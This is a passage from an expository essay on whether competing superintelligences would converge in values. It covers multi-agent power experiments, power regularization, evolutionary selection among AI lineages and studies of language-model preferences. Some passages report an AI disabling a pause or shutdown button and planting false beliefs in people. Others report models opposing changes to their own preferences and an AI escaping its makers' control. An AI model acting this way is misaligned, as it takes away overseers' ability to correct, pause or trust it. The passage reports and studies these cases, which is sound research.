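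They then varied how similar the goals were by giving the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. As the correlation between the agents' rewards increased, the correlation between their POWER rose steadily, reaching zero when the reward correlation was about 0.2. Below that, the agents were still rivals over positions, even when their final values overlapped weakly.

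Harris and Suo repeated the experiment with independent rewards in a 31-cell maze with 961 states. They compared short-sighted agents, with a discount rate γ of 0.1, with far-sighted ones, with a γ of 0.99. In some runs, they also barred the agents from occupying the same cell, so that one could block the other.

| Correlation between the agents' POWER | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
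|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four results are negative, but the rule against sharing a cell makes short-sighted agents less opposed and far-sighted agents more opposed. Short-sighted agents are less opposed because standing next to each other now restricts both, so they share an interest in keeping their distance. For example, in one state H stands beside A in a corridor, and in another A is further away at a junction. When the agents can pass through each other, H's POWER is higher in the first state (0.680) than in the second (0.653). When they can't, it is lower in the first (0.640) than in the second (0.651).

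Far-sighted agents can benefit from slower strategies. The maze has a dead-end corridor in the top right, and under the new rule A can stand at its mouth and trap H inside. A's POWER is highest in the states where it is close enough to do this, and H's is very low in the same states. The researchers noticed that this option began to affect A's POWER rather abruptly, somewhere above a γ of 0.9. With a lower γ, an agent discounts the future too heavily to gain much from a trap that takes several steps to close and brings its benefits slowly.

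Apart from the trap, A's POWER hardly depends on where H is, because A has learned H's policy and can work around it from almost any position. The rivalry is therefore mostly one-sided. The weaker agent has a lot to lose from the stronger agent's freedom, but the stronger agent is nearly indifferent to the weaker agent's freedom until it finds a way to profit from removing it.

### Why unrelated goals led to rivalry

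Surprisingly, the agents were rivals even when they could walk through each other and had no limited resources to compete for. Harris and Suo note that the experiments define each agent's rewards over both agents' positions, not just its own. When A moves one cell, H faces a completely different set of rewards. H therefore has strong preferences about where A stands, but A moves to pursue its own goals.

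An invented example shows how this leads to rivalry. H and A each stand in one of two cells, so there are four possible pairs of positions. Each agent assigns each pair a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

If A is stuck, H can choose between two pairs and gets the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. If A can move and has an unrelated goal, its choice is effectively a coin toss to H. H can then only pick the cell whose two possible outcomes have the better average, which gives it 37/60, or about 0.62. Being able to move and respond to H's choice raises A's own average from 1/2 to 2/3.

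If H and A have identical goals, a free A picks whichever of the two remaining pairs is better for both. Each then gets 47/60, or about 0.78.

| | H's average | A's average |
|---|---|---|
| A is stuck, unrelated goals | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A can move, unrelated goals | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| A can move, identical goals | 0.78 | 0.78 |

H prefers A to be free if they share a goal and stuck if they don't, as in the experiments. If their goals are identical with probability p and unrelated otherwise, H's average when A can move is (37 + 10p)/60, which exceeds 2/3 only if p is above 0.3. Again, a little agreement isn't enough, because H's gains from shared goals must outweigh its losses when A moves the pair somewhere H dislikes.

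Now suppose that H cares only about which cell it occupies. It gets 2/3 whether or not A can move, so it is indifferent to A's freedom. The experiments on the 3×3 board therefore show only that agents with unrelated goals will tend to be rivals when each agent's goals depend on things the other can change. Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every pair of positions, so nearly every goal depended on the other agent's position.

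That assumption is strong for two agents on a board, but less strong for two superintelligences in one region. A paperclip maker doesn't care where the staple maker stands, but it does care about the steel that the staple maker can move. The experiments may therefore be a fair picture of agents whose goals concern the same materials. The assumption becomes implausible only when the agents live far apart or want different materials.

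The assumption that H follows a fixed policy is harder to accept when both agents are superintelligent, because it means H can't learn to avoid the corridor, disable A in advance or offer A a deal. In the two-cell example, if the agents could reveal their goals and commit to moving to whichever of the four pairs has the highest total value, each would get about 0.71 on average, which is more than H gets when A is stuck. H would then want A to be free to move, even though their goals were still unrelated. Bargaining is one of the main ways out of rivalry, so without it the experimental results probably overstate how hostile agents of similar ability would be.

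The definition barely applies to agents of similar ability. A reader asked how it would handle chess, where a player with pieces in the centre of the board seems powerful because it can respond to whatever the opponent does. The reply was that the definition could represent only a human playing against a superintelligent AI, not a game between equals.

A single correlation can also hide conflicts in particular states. Two friends building things together in Minecraft may have prospects that rise and fall together in most states but still compete for a block of gold that only one of them can mine. A high overall correlation between H's and A's rewards also doesn't help H if A's favourite state is H's worst, because A will head for that state.

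Harris and Suo described their findings as existence proofs from a handful of examples, not a systematic study. They ran hundreds of experiments but covered only a few in detail, and all of these used rewards drawn uniformly and independently for each state. They pointed out that real-life rewards are sparser, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest. They still thought the rivalry was fairly robust, and said it would be good news if they were wrong.

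### The same goal without complete trust

In the experiments, a shared goal removed the rivalry completely. One reader asked whether this would still hold with imperfect information. Suppose two agents want to build the same house, but neither can see the other's inner workings. Each might think that if it dies, it can't be sure the house will turn out right. Each would then gather resources to protect itself and end up fighting the other over them. The reply was that the model couldn't address this, because A knows everything relevant about H's policy when it trains, and H trains without considering A at all, so neither is uncertain about the other.

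The reader's reasoning seems right but incomplete, because the agents may have little to gain by fighting. Suppose there are enough materials for one house, and A is 98% sure that H would build the house they both want. A expects 1 house if it has the materials and 0.98 if H has them. A would therefore rather have them, and H, reasoning the same way, would too. But A gains only 0.02 of a house by winning, so if a fight has more than a 2% chance of destroying the materials, A does better to let H have them. Mistrust can make agents with the same goal into rivals, but they should fight only if they expect to lose less by fighting than by letting the other have the materials. If A were only 60% sure of H, it would accept a risk of up to 40%.

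Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in teams whose agents share one reward, but where any agent might fail, come under attack or acquire a new incentive. They define B's power over A as the amount A would lose if B, for a single step, did the worst thing it could to A. POWER, by contrast, measures what an agent can achieve for itself. B's power over A is also relative, so if A would lose the same 10 points whatever B did, B has no power over A.

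Each agent then maximises its reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. In the simplest example, a player chooses between a risky action worth 3, which the other player can reduce to 0, and a safe action worth 2 whatever the other does. The risky action gives the other player 3 units of power, so its adjusted value is 3 − 3λ. The safe action gives the other player no power, so its value stays at 2, and the player should choose it if λ is above 1/3. The weight λ works like an estimate of the chance of betrayal, since an ordinary reward maximiser would be indifferent between the two actions if it thought the other player had a one-in-three chance of attacking (2/3 × 3 = 2).

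Li and Dennis use this connection to prove that a stable set of strategies always exists, even in games where the players have different rewards. The usual proof doesn't work because an agent's penalty depends on the strategies. They instead construct a second game in which an adversary occasionally takes control of one player. They also find that the penalty has to apply in every situation, including ones that should never arise. If agents counted only the power others had over them at the start, they would go back to relying completely on an agent as soon as it had misbehaved, because their model allowed for only one betrayal.

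The researchers tested the idea in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make soup. The cooks can use a shared pot close to both of them or private pots further away. The most productive arrangement is for one cook to use the shared pot, but the other can then ruin the soup with a wrong ingredient. Agents rewarded only for soup earned about 105. When the researchers also penalised power at every step, with a λ of 0.25, the agents earned about 94, and each had much less power over the other.

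| | Reward | Power over the first cook | Power over the second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty on power | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Penalty on power | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

The agents gave up a tenth of their reward to cut their exposure to each other by about 60%. In another version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion that took away 100,000 points. A penalty on power with a λ of only 0.0001 was enough to steer the agents away from the shared pot. An alternative method, which added occasional hostile actions to training, mostly failed to protect both agents in that version because the hostile actions were too rare for them to learn much from.

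The agents in all of these experiments had identical rewards, so the results show that an agent can have reason to limit another's power over it even when they share the same goal, if it isn't sure the other will act on that goal. The worry about betrayal that can divide allies with merged goals could therefore also arise between superintelligences that had shared their final values from the start. But the agents' caution came from λ, which Li and Dennis chose and wrote into the objective.

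### Giving an agent the aim of empowering others

One can also write the opposite concern into an objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving an AI the explicit aim of increasing human power. They don't want the AI to guess what people's goals actually are, because those goals change and are hard to infer. Instead, it considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, and estimates the probability V(g) that the person could achieve each goal g, given what they know, how well they reason and how others behave. With the settings used in their experiment, the person's power is

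W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

summed over the possible goals. Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Squaring makes reliability count. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, could end up with any of four outcomes but has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

The AI then adds up −2^(−W) over everyone. A person's first bit of power raises their term in this sum from −1 to −0.5, and the second raises it only from −0.5 to −0.25. Taking someone's last bit lowers the sum by 0.5, and no gain to one other person who already has at least one bit can offset that. The AI also maximises "softly", usually picking actions that score well instead of always picking the top one. Heitzig and Potham hope this will limit the damage if the formula misses something important about power.

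They tested the proposal on a small board where a locked door stood between a human and the human's goal. The robot didn't know the goal, and its only reward was human power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step aside so that the human could get through. Harris and Suo's far-sighted A had learned to stand in a corridor to keep H in. The two agents learned opposite behaviour on similar boards because A's objective, unlike the robot's, gave no weight to the other agent's prospects.

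An agent with this aim would still acquire some of the usual instrumental values. Heitzig and Potham work out that it would generally leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because once destroyed it could never help anyone again. If it thought itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. It might also gain power without seeking it, for example if it shared its research but humans could not understand some of the results well enough to use them. It could have reason to give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that the aim may be safer than maximising a direct measure of human utility, and call for independent researchers to look for ways it could fail.

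The aim "that humans have power" doesn't refer to the agent that holds it, so two superintelligences designed to have this aim would share a final value. Each could welcome the other's growth as long as it trusted the other to keep the aim, because a more capable ally would give humans more options.

Suppose instead that A's aim covered the power of every agent, including a staple maker B. A would then have some reason to help B whatever B's goal was, which neither the theorems nor the experiments could establish. But the formula that protects weak agents would give A little reason to help B once B was powerful. If B has no power, its first bit adds 0.5 to A's total, but if B already has 10 bits, the next one adds only about 0.0005. A would then do far more good by its own standard by helping almost any other agent, and would oppose B's growth if it took away even a small part of anyone's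 first bit.

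## Whether competition pushes values together, from 2022

A designer can make an agent care about the power of others by writing that aim into its objective. A value can also become common without anyone choosing it, if agents that hold it grow faster than those that don't. This kind of selection doesn't require agents to change their minds or make deals, so it could create an attractor even among agents that protect their goals perfectly.

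Suppose two lineages of AIs begin with equal resources, where a lineage is an agent together with the copies and successors it builds. Both earn 5% a year on what they own. The first reinvests all of it. The second spends a fifth of its earnings on paperclips, which it values for their own sake, and so grows by only 4%. After t years, the first lineage owns

1.05ᵗ / (1.05ᵗ + 1.04ᵗ)

of the total, which is about 72% after 100 years and 99% after 500.

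The second lineage also grows, and after 500 years it owns about 330 million times what it started with. The first lineage's growth harms it only if the two compete for the same matter. But if matter is scarce enough for them to compete, they may run out of it early. If they can reach only 90 times as much matter as they began with, they will have claimed all of it after about a century, when the second lineage still owns 28%. A small growth advantage therefore needs a lot of time and available matter to determine which values survive.

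### Copying the faster lineage

Spending early is also a mistake by the second lineage's own standards if it values later paperclips as much as earlier ones. Starting with one unit of resources, it spends 12.4 units on paperclips over the first century and has 50.5 left, a total of 62.9. If it had reinvested everything, it would have 131.5 units to turn into paperclips at the end of the century.

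The AI researcher Paul Christiano discusses a general version of this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, and an extra move never hurts. Similarly, an agent with one final goal can usually adopt whatever plan for gaining resources works for an agent with a different one.

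Christiano takes his opening example from Jessica Taylor. In it, an AI with goals that humans don't share controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI does. Humans would expect to keep 99% of the total, even though the AI is trying to take it from them.

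If every lineage can copy the best strategy, selection removes impatience but leaves final goals varied, because patient paperclip makers and patient staple makers behave alike while the competition lasts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that reinforcement learning can favour quite different motivations equally.

Competition would select against some goals, however. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible this century has to stop reinvesting before the century ends, and an agent that wants nobody to burn a star can't copy a rival that burns stars for fuel. The surviving goals would be ones that agents could postpone and that didn't rule out the means of competing. Those goals could still differ, with some agents wanting paperclips and others wanting staples or statues.

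### Successors that may not share the goal

Postponing a goal for centuries is useful only if some agent still has the goal at the end. Since 2022, critics of the strategy-stealing reply have argued that preserving the goal that long takes a lot of resources. To grow, an agent has to build successors, send copies to distant places and redesign itself, and at each step it risks creating an agent with a different goal. An agent that only wants its successors to be powerful, whatever they do with the power, can skip most of the checks that an agent that wants paperclips has to make.

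If checking reduces growth from 5% to 4%, the careful lineage's share again falls to 28% after a century. Patience doesn't help this time, because the lineage is already reinvesting everything it can.

But carelessness can also reduce the number of agents that hold a value. In the invented figures below, checking slows a lineage's growth but keeps more of its members from drifting to other values each year.

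| Checking | Growth of the whole lineage | Members that drift each year | Growth of the original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Some | 4.7% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Complete | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The lineage that does some checking spreads its values fastest. If the real trade-offs are like this, values would keep changing slowly and competition would keep selecting among them. There is weak historical support for this, since some countries that founded colonies lost control of them but still influenced the world more than countries that founded none.

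Whether this pressure lasts depends on how the effort required for checking changes. Once a superintelligence has verified a design, it can copy the design exactly, using error correction, and needs to check again only when it wants a better one. The pressure should therefore be strongest while technology is improving quickly, and could almost disappear if improvement stops. However, a superintelligence without an explicit utility function might not know what to preserve.

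Even permanent competition wouldn't necessarily lead every lineage to the same values. What succeeds depends largely on what everyone else is doing, and many arrangements can be stable. Animals still carry traits their ancestors had hundreds of millions of years ago, despite harsh competition throughout.

The value that benefits from skipping the checks is "that my successors have power". It allows the successors to want many different things, but they must be the holder's own descendants. Two lineages that both had this value would each be glad to see their own descendants take the other's matter.

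### Expanding civilisations and locusts

Such a race would have the most room in space. Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) claims that some values lead to more expansion than others, so the civilisations and AIs that control the most territory will tend to have those values. Buhler considers this trivially true and is unsure how much it matters.

Buhler separates selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. For the first, he cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 1998 that colonists far out on an expanding frontier, where nobody owns the resources ahead, should come to value mainly whatever keeps them at the frontier. If a civilisation fixes its values early, selection within it stops, and only competition with other civilisations remains. Buhler thinks there is much more room for selection within a civilisation that hasn't fixed its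 values.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose one civilisation starts expanding at once, while another spends a million years deciding whether to expand and then does so at the same speed. A billion years after the first one started, if they haven't met, the second has a radius 0.1% smaller and fills about 0.3% less space. But a faction that waited a million years while its neighbours expanded would find everything nearby taken. One commenter also pointed out that if good propulsion is available, even slightly expansionist civilisations will spread at nearly the speed of light.

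Buhler also presents the strategy-stealing reply, under the name "convergent preemptive colonization". Agents that don't value expansion for its own sake may still colonise first to avoid falling behind, and pursue their own values later. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who want as many rich, happy lives as possible would expand almost as readily as agents who want only to expand. Another commenter suggested a case where this fails. If the only route to advanced technology involves creating minds that suffer, a civilisation that strongly objects to suffering will refuse to take it and lose to one that doesn't object. If there are other routes, it can take one of those instead.

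AI could undo some of this past selection. A third commenter pointed out that evolution and culture have shaped the values of any species that reaches space, but an AI that escapes its makers' control may have values much closer to random. Selection among superintelligences would then start again from a wide range of goals.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the limits of strategy stealing in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He distinguishes these limits from a more familiar problem, in which competition leaves everyone worse off than they could be. Two paperclip makers racing for the same galaxies might each burn most of their matter for speed, and both would gain from an agreement to go slower. Such an agreement doesn't help against what Carlsmith calls locusts, which have no wish to slow down because they want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust will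 burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maker could copy this only by burning the matter it wanted to turn into paperclips.

That is true of a locust that cares about speed, but one that cared only about how much it consumed in total might accept a slower race in return for a larger share of the galaxies.

Carlsmith lists other ways a final goal could be a handicap. An agent may refuse to lie or steal, may have frail biological humans to protect, or may stop to reflect while a less cautious rival goes ahead. He also suspects a gradual pressure towards locusts, because an agent that begins to value useful things for their own sake might gain a competitive advantage. That pressure would bring about what the 2008 proposals recommended, even if nobody accepted them. But the advantage should be tiny when a superintelligence can work out in a moment that growth will bring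 it more paperclips. It becomes large only when growth and paperclips conflict, as when an agent would have to burn matter for fuel that it could have made into paperclips.

The outcome also depends on whether agents can defend what they hold. If defence has the advantage in space, locusts can beat other lineages only to unclaimed matter, and a slower lineage keeps what it already has. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence has this advantage, and so estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence.

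Paperclip makers and staple makers would both have an interest in preventing anyone from building locusts. This would be a shared value of a sort, but it is opposition to a third party's optimisation, and it would give neither of them a reason to welcome the other's optimisation.

### Two kinds of locust

One kind of locust might want matter to be consumed regardless of who consumes it, which is an agent-neutral value, while another might want its own lineage to consume it, which is an agent-relative value. Only the agent-neutral value would make allies of the agents that shared it.

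Suppose two locusts from different lineages arrive at a star with 10 units of the matter they need to build copies. A neutral locust shares the star or gives it up, because it doesn't mind which of them uses it and a fight would only cause delay. A selfish locust insists on taking everything. If both are selfish, they fight and destroy 4 units, which leaves each with 3 on average.

| | B yields | B insists |
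|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 10 |
| **A insists** | A 10, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |

A selfish locust gets more than a neutral one would, 10 instead of 5 when it meets a neutral locust and 3 instead of 0 when it meets a selfish one. If the locusts meet at random and build copies in proportion to what they get, the neutral ones die out. The survivors then get 3 per meeting, less than the 5 that a population of neutral locusts would have got.

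So even if competition rewards the wish to expand, it doesn't follow that superintelligences would want one another to expand. When agents meet at random, selection favours those that want their own lineage to expand over those that value expansion by anyone. The neutral value needs further protection, such as agents being able to recognise partners, meeting repeatedly, or tending to meet others who share it.

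### Competition that produces cooperation

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned the common fear that competition among many AIs would gradually eliminate every value except the drive to reproduce. He pointed to plankton, which compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single best kind has replaced the rest. When one kind becomes common, others do well by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

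The contest over stars can work this way if fighting is more destructive. Suppose two locusts that both insist each lose 2 units instead of gaining 3. If nearly everyone insists, yielding is now the better choice, because getting nothing is better than losing 2. If nearly everyone yields, insisting is better. The population settles at about 29% that yield and 71% that insist, where both kinds get about 1.4 units per meeting, so competition preserves both kinds instead of making them more alike.

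Millidge then argues that competition created many of the values people care about most. Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals that don't, and cooperation lasts only if the group punishes cheats. He attributes affection and friendship to the benefits of mutual help, curiosity to the need to explore, and anger to the need to punish. More abstract values, such as justice and honour, spread because they help large societies work together. If these pressures are general, competing AIs might develop recognisably similar values.

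He thinks this requires certain conditions:

- The agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They have something to gain from trade or joint work.
- They can deceive and betray one another, but can also detect and punish it.
- They communicate well, and remember how others have behaved.
- They can't calculate the best action afresh in every case, so they rely on general rules.

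Repeated meetings show why memory matters. In the original contest over stars, suppose the same two locusts meet again with probability δ after each meeting, and that each will share until the other insists, and will insist from then on. An agent that always shares averages 5 per meeting. If it insists from the start, it gets 10 once and then 3 at every later meeting, which is a weighted average of

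10(1 − δ) + 3δ = 10 − 7δ.

Sharing is at least as good when δ is 5/7 (about 71%) or more. An agent that expects to meet the same partners for millions of years easily satisfies this condition.

The calculation works for two agents that care only about their own lineages, so it doesn't require either to value the other. Critics of the talk focused on this gap. One distinguished caring about friendship for its own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful, and argued that a habit learned for its usefulness is fragile. Someone who has used one appointment calendar for five years will switch when they learn that another is better. Similarly, an agent that cooperates out of habit would drop its partners once it saw that betraying them was more useful. Another critic compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but aren't valued by anyone for their own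 sake.

Human friendship isn't fragile in this way, because evolution made it a final value. Evolution could do this partly because our ancestors couldn't work out the game theory themselves. Millidge recognises that a superintelligence might be able to calculate exactly when to betray its partners, and so not need general rules. He also notes that superintelligences might merge instead of competing, which would remove the need for many of these values. In reply to critics, he said competition can produce goodness but doesn't do so systematically. He thinks cooperation may be a large attractor, though it need not include humans or resemble what we call good.

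The equal-power condition limits what kind of concern for others competition could favour. In the repeated contest, A benefits from a partner that survives and can share. If B becomes strong enough to win every fight without loss, it no longer has to fear A's retaliation, and A gets nothing. Millidge observes that being more powerful than any other single agent is very different from being more powerful than all of them together, so coalitions could restrain B for some time. A therefore has reason to want B to be capable enough to be a useful partner but not much more capable than that, which is narrower than wanting optimisation in general.

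### Intelligence as an end in itself

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which the blogger lumpenspace published in April 2026, describes a much more specific attractor. Lumpenspace accepts that strange minds are possible and that a superintelligence might understand human morality perfectly without caring about it, but denies that a mind which keeps improving itself would remain devoted to a simple goal it picked up in training. Lumpenspace argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals lead directly to more intelligence and more options have an advantage.

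The argument draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who rejects the usual division between means and ends. He argues that under selection, self-preservation, resources and greater intelligence stop being tools for reaching some arbitrary goal and become the goal. Intelligence matters most because it improves every other means. Lumpenspace adds that this has already partly happened to humans. A drive to explore the next valley became a desire to map the oldest light in the universe, and people who began by seeking status ended up doing abstract mathematics.

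The most definite mechanism in the post is that a simple goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. As a paperclip maximiser learns more physics, it must keep translating "paperclip" into its new description of the world, and must resist changes that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that wants intelligence itself has less to translate, so lumpenspace expects it to win a long race.

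The effect depends on how much translation slows growth. If it reduces growth from 5% to 4%, the paperclip maker is soon far behind. For a superintelligence that can store a precise description of a paperclip, the reduction might be more like 5% to 4.999%. The rival's share would then be about 50.1% after 500 years and would take around 100,000 years to reach 72%. No lineage can grow by 5% for that long. Even one that began with a single atom would need all of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe in under 4,000 years. Tiny disadvantages could still matter later, in races to claim particular stars, but steady growth couldn't last long enough for them to build up.

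Many critics said the post attacked a claim nobody had made, since the orthogonality thesis allows some goals to be far more likely than others to emerge from competition. Bostrom's version does allow this, but Lumpenspace was targeting a further assumption, common in informal arguments, that real training and competition are likely to produce a superintelligence with a petty goal. The selection argument is relevant to that assumption, even if it doesn't challenge the thesis itself.

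Others doubted that new knowledge changes goals as much as lumpenspace supposes. Physics students who learn quantum mechanics revise their whole picture of matter, but they don't usually change their taste in art. Lumpenspace's supporters answered that a superintelligence would undergo far greater changes, and that some discoveries do alter what people want, as when they lose their religious faith. Learning clearly changes people's goals in some cases and not in others, but neither kind of case gives much reason to think that a superintelligence's new goal would be intelligence.

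It is also doubtful that greater intelligence always wins. A commenter pointed out that ants are very successful, and that if copying is easy, the world might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents over a few clever ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the universe, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is a good reply about ants, but very simple AIs, unlike ants, could copy useful designs from cleverer ones.

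Lumpenspace regards early victory as the strongest objection. A superintelligence with a petty goal might win decisively once and then have no rivals left to select against it. Lumpenspace answers that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, all of which demand intelligence. That seems true, but the winner could do all this and keep its goal. A superintelligence that uses 60% of its matter for security can still make paperclips from the other 40%.

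If Land were right, superintelligences might have a final value very close to valuing optimisation itself. The value "that there be more intelligence" doesn't specify whose intelligence, so one superintelligence would have reason to welcome another's improvement, and even to hand over its computers to a rival that could use them better. But an agent that did this would have fewer resources for copying itself, like the locust that gave up its star. The selection argument therefore supports "that my lineage become more intelligent" much better than the neutral version. Two superintelligences with the lineage version would agree that intelligence is the highest end but compete for the matter needed to build it.

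### Meeting one's own kind

Economists have studied more formally when selection can favour something other than self-interest. The best-known result is in *Homo Moralis* (2013), by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs and play a game that offers both players the same choices and payoffs. The payoffs determine how fast each type multiplies, but each player acts on its own preferences, which may differ from the payoffs. Neither player can see the other's preferences.

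Alger and Weibull also allow matching to be assortative, meaning that individuals are more likely than chance to meet others of their own type. They measure this with σ, the probability that a member of a newly arisen, very rare type meets another member of that type. This probability is 0 if everyone meets at random and 1 if each type meets only itself.

The preferences that selection favours have the form

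U(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x),

where x is the player's own action, y is the other player's, and π is the player's own payoff. The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is the payoff the player would get if the other did the same thing, and κ is the weight it puts on this. Alger and Weibull prove that preferences with κ equal to σ are stable against small numbers of newcomers, provided they lead to a single definite choice. Preferences that lead to different behaviour are unstable if a suitable newcomer can arise.

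In the locust example, each locust gets 5 if they all yield. A rare locust that insists gets 3 when it meets its own kind, which happens with probability σ, and 10 otherwise, so it averages 10 − 7σ. It does worse than the locusts that yield if σ is above 5/7. For a player with these preferences whose partner will yield, yielding is worth 5 and insisting is worth (1 − κ) × 10 + κ × 3 = 10 − 7κ, so it yields if κ is above 5/7. The weight κ makes the player act as though it had taken into account how often its descendants will meet one another. If σ is 0, selection favours pure self-interest, as it did when the locusts met at random.

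Some of the conditions could hold among superintelligences. If one lineage spreads through space by copying itself, most of its members' neighbours will be relatives. A copy that changes slightly will fill the region around it with descendants that share the change, so σ could be high. The theorem also requires a large population whose members reproduce according to their payoffs. Trillions of competing copies might meet this condition, but three superintelligences that never reproduce would not.

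The condition that players can't see each other's preferences is less plausible if superintelligences can read each other's code, but visible preferences needn't make cooperation harder. A locust that could recognise its own kind might share with them and insist against everyone else. It would get 5 from its own kind and 3 from selfish locusts, so it would never do worse than a selfish locust in a mostly selfish population, and it could spread without assortative matching.

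Without such recognition, a lineage shaped by meetings among its own members would be vulnerable to strangers. If κ is close to 1, an agent yields even to a stranger that insists, and gets nothing. Where members often met strangers, selection would favour a lower κ or an ability to tell relatives from strangers, even if members that rarely met strangers went on treating one another well.

These preferences don't include a wish for the other player to succeed, either. Both terms in the formula are payoffs to the agent, and the second is the payoff it would get if the other player copied its action. If a neighbour discovered a new source of energy that had no effect on the agent's own payoffs, the agent's utility would not change.

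## Evidence from present AI systems, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, researchers have looked for shared values in large language models, AI systems that learn to write from huge amounts of text. These models get their preferences from training, whereas the agents in the theorems and simulations get theirs from a formula that a theorist picked. But companies train the models on much the same text for much the same job, so they can give similar answers, or help each other, without ever having had different values that could converge.

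### Ranking 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only A or B. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

They then fitted utilities to the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ, but its utility on any one occasion varies around that average with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

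P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks x about 76% of the time.

A model's preferences are coherent, in this sense, if the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of triples of outcomes would form a cycle. For the largest models, under 1% of triples did.

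Some of the models' answers resemble the convergent instrumental values. The answers of more capable models showed more opposition to future changes in their own preferences, as Bostrom's goal-content integrity would predict. But preference for non-coercive power was moderate at every level of capability, and aversion to coercive power mostly increased with capability. This evidence consists only of answers to questions, from systems trained on a great deal of human writing about AI.

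Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. More capable models had more similar lists, even when they came from different developers. The researchers suspect this is due to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, because developers use overlapping collections of text.

Noise could also explain part of the trend. If a weak model answers erratically, its list won't closely match another model's, even if their underlying preferences are similar. Suppose two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.8. If half the variation in each measured list is noise, the measured correlation is 0.4, and if only 5% is noise, it is 0.76. The measured similarity would almost double without any change in the underlying preferences. One could check for this by giving each model the same questions again, measuring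 how consistent its answers are, and correcting the similarities for the inconsistency.

Two models could agree perfectly on this test and still not be allies, because some outcomes refer to whichever model is answering. If both rank "You receive a pet parrot" highly, they share an agent-relative value. Each wants a parrot for itself, and they might want the same one. If both rank the outcome in which AIs can own property highly, they want the same thing. The similarity score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of agreement.

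GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. This is a kind of concern for other agents, but an agent can care about another's wellbeing without wanting the other to achieve its goals.

### The same model in another setting

The finding that models have coherent preferences has held up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted the remaining choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

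A coherent ranking may still depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's working context changes how it ranks countries. The wording of a question matters too. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) showed this with the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever sacrifices one person to save several. An earlier study had asked "Should I pull the lever?", which can prompt a model to refuse or to say what it thinks the user wants to hear. With better wording, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer at least 99% of the time, in agreement with OpenAI's reasoning models. Poor wording can make models with similar values look different, and it could presumably also hide real differences.

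In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models from ten providers choose between two questions or work tasks and then start on the one they chose. Coherence again rose with capability. The researchers ranked ten types of question by each model's choices, and the median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79. All the models tended to avoid ethical judgements and product recommendations.

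The models agreed less about work tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Correlations were typically 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs had almost none. Two random rankings of nine items would have a correlation of 0.5 or more nearly one time in ten, so agreement within a single pair means little, but chance is unlikely to explain the pattern across all 190 pairs. Models tended to resemble others of similar capability. This could be because values change with capability, or because those models had similar training.

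Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain some of these preferences. For example, developers often reward models for tedious work, yet the models choose less of it when they can. If they are right, the models share more than the opinions they absorbed from text. But these preferences are agent-relative, since they concern what the model itself does.

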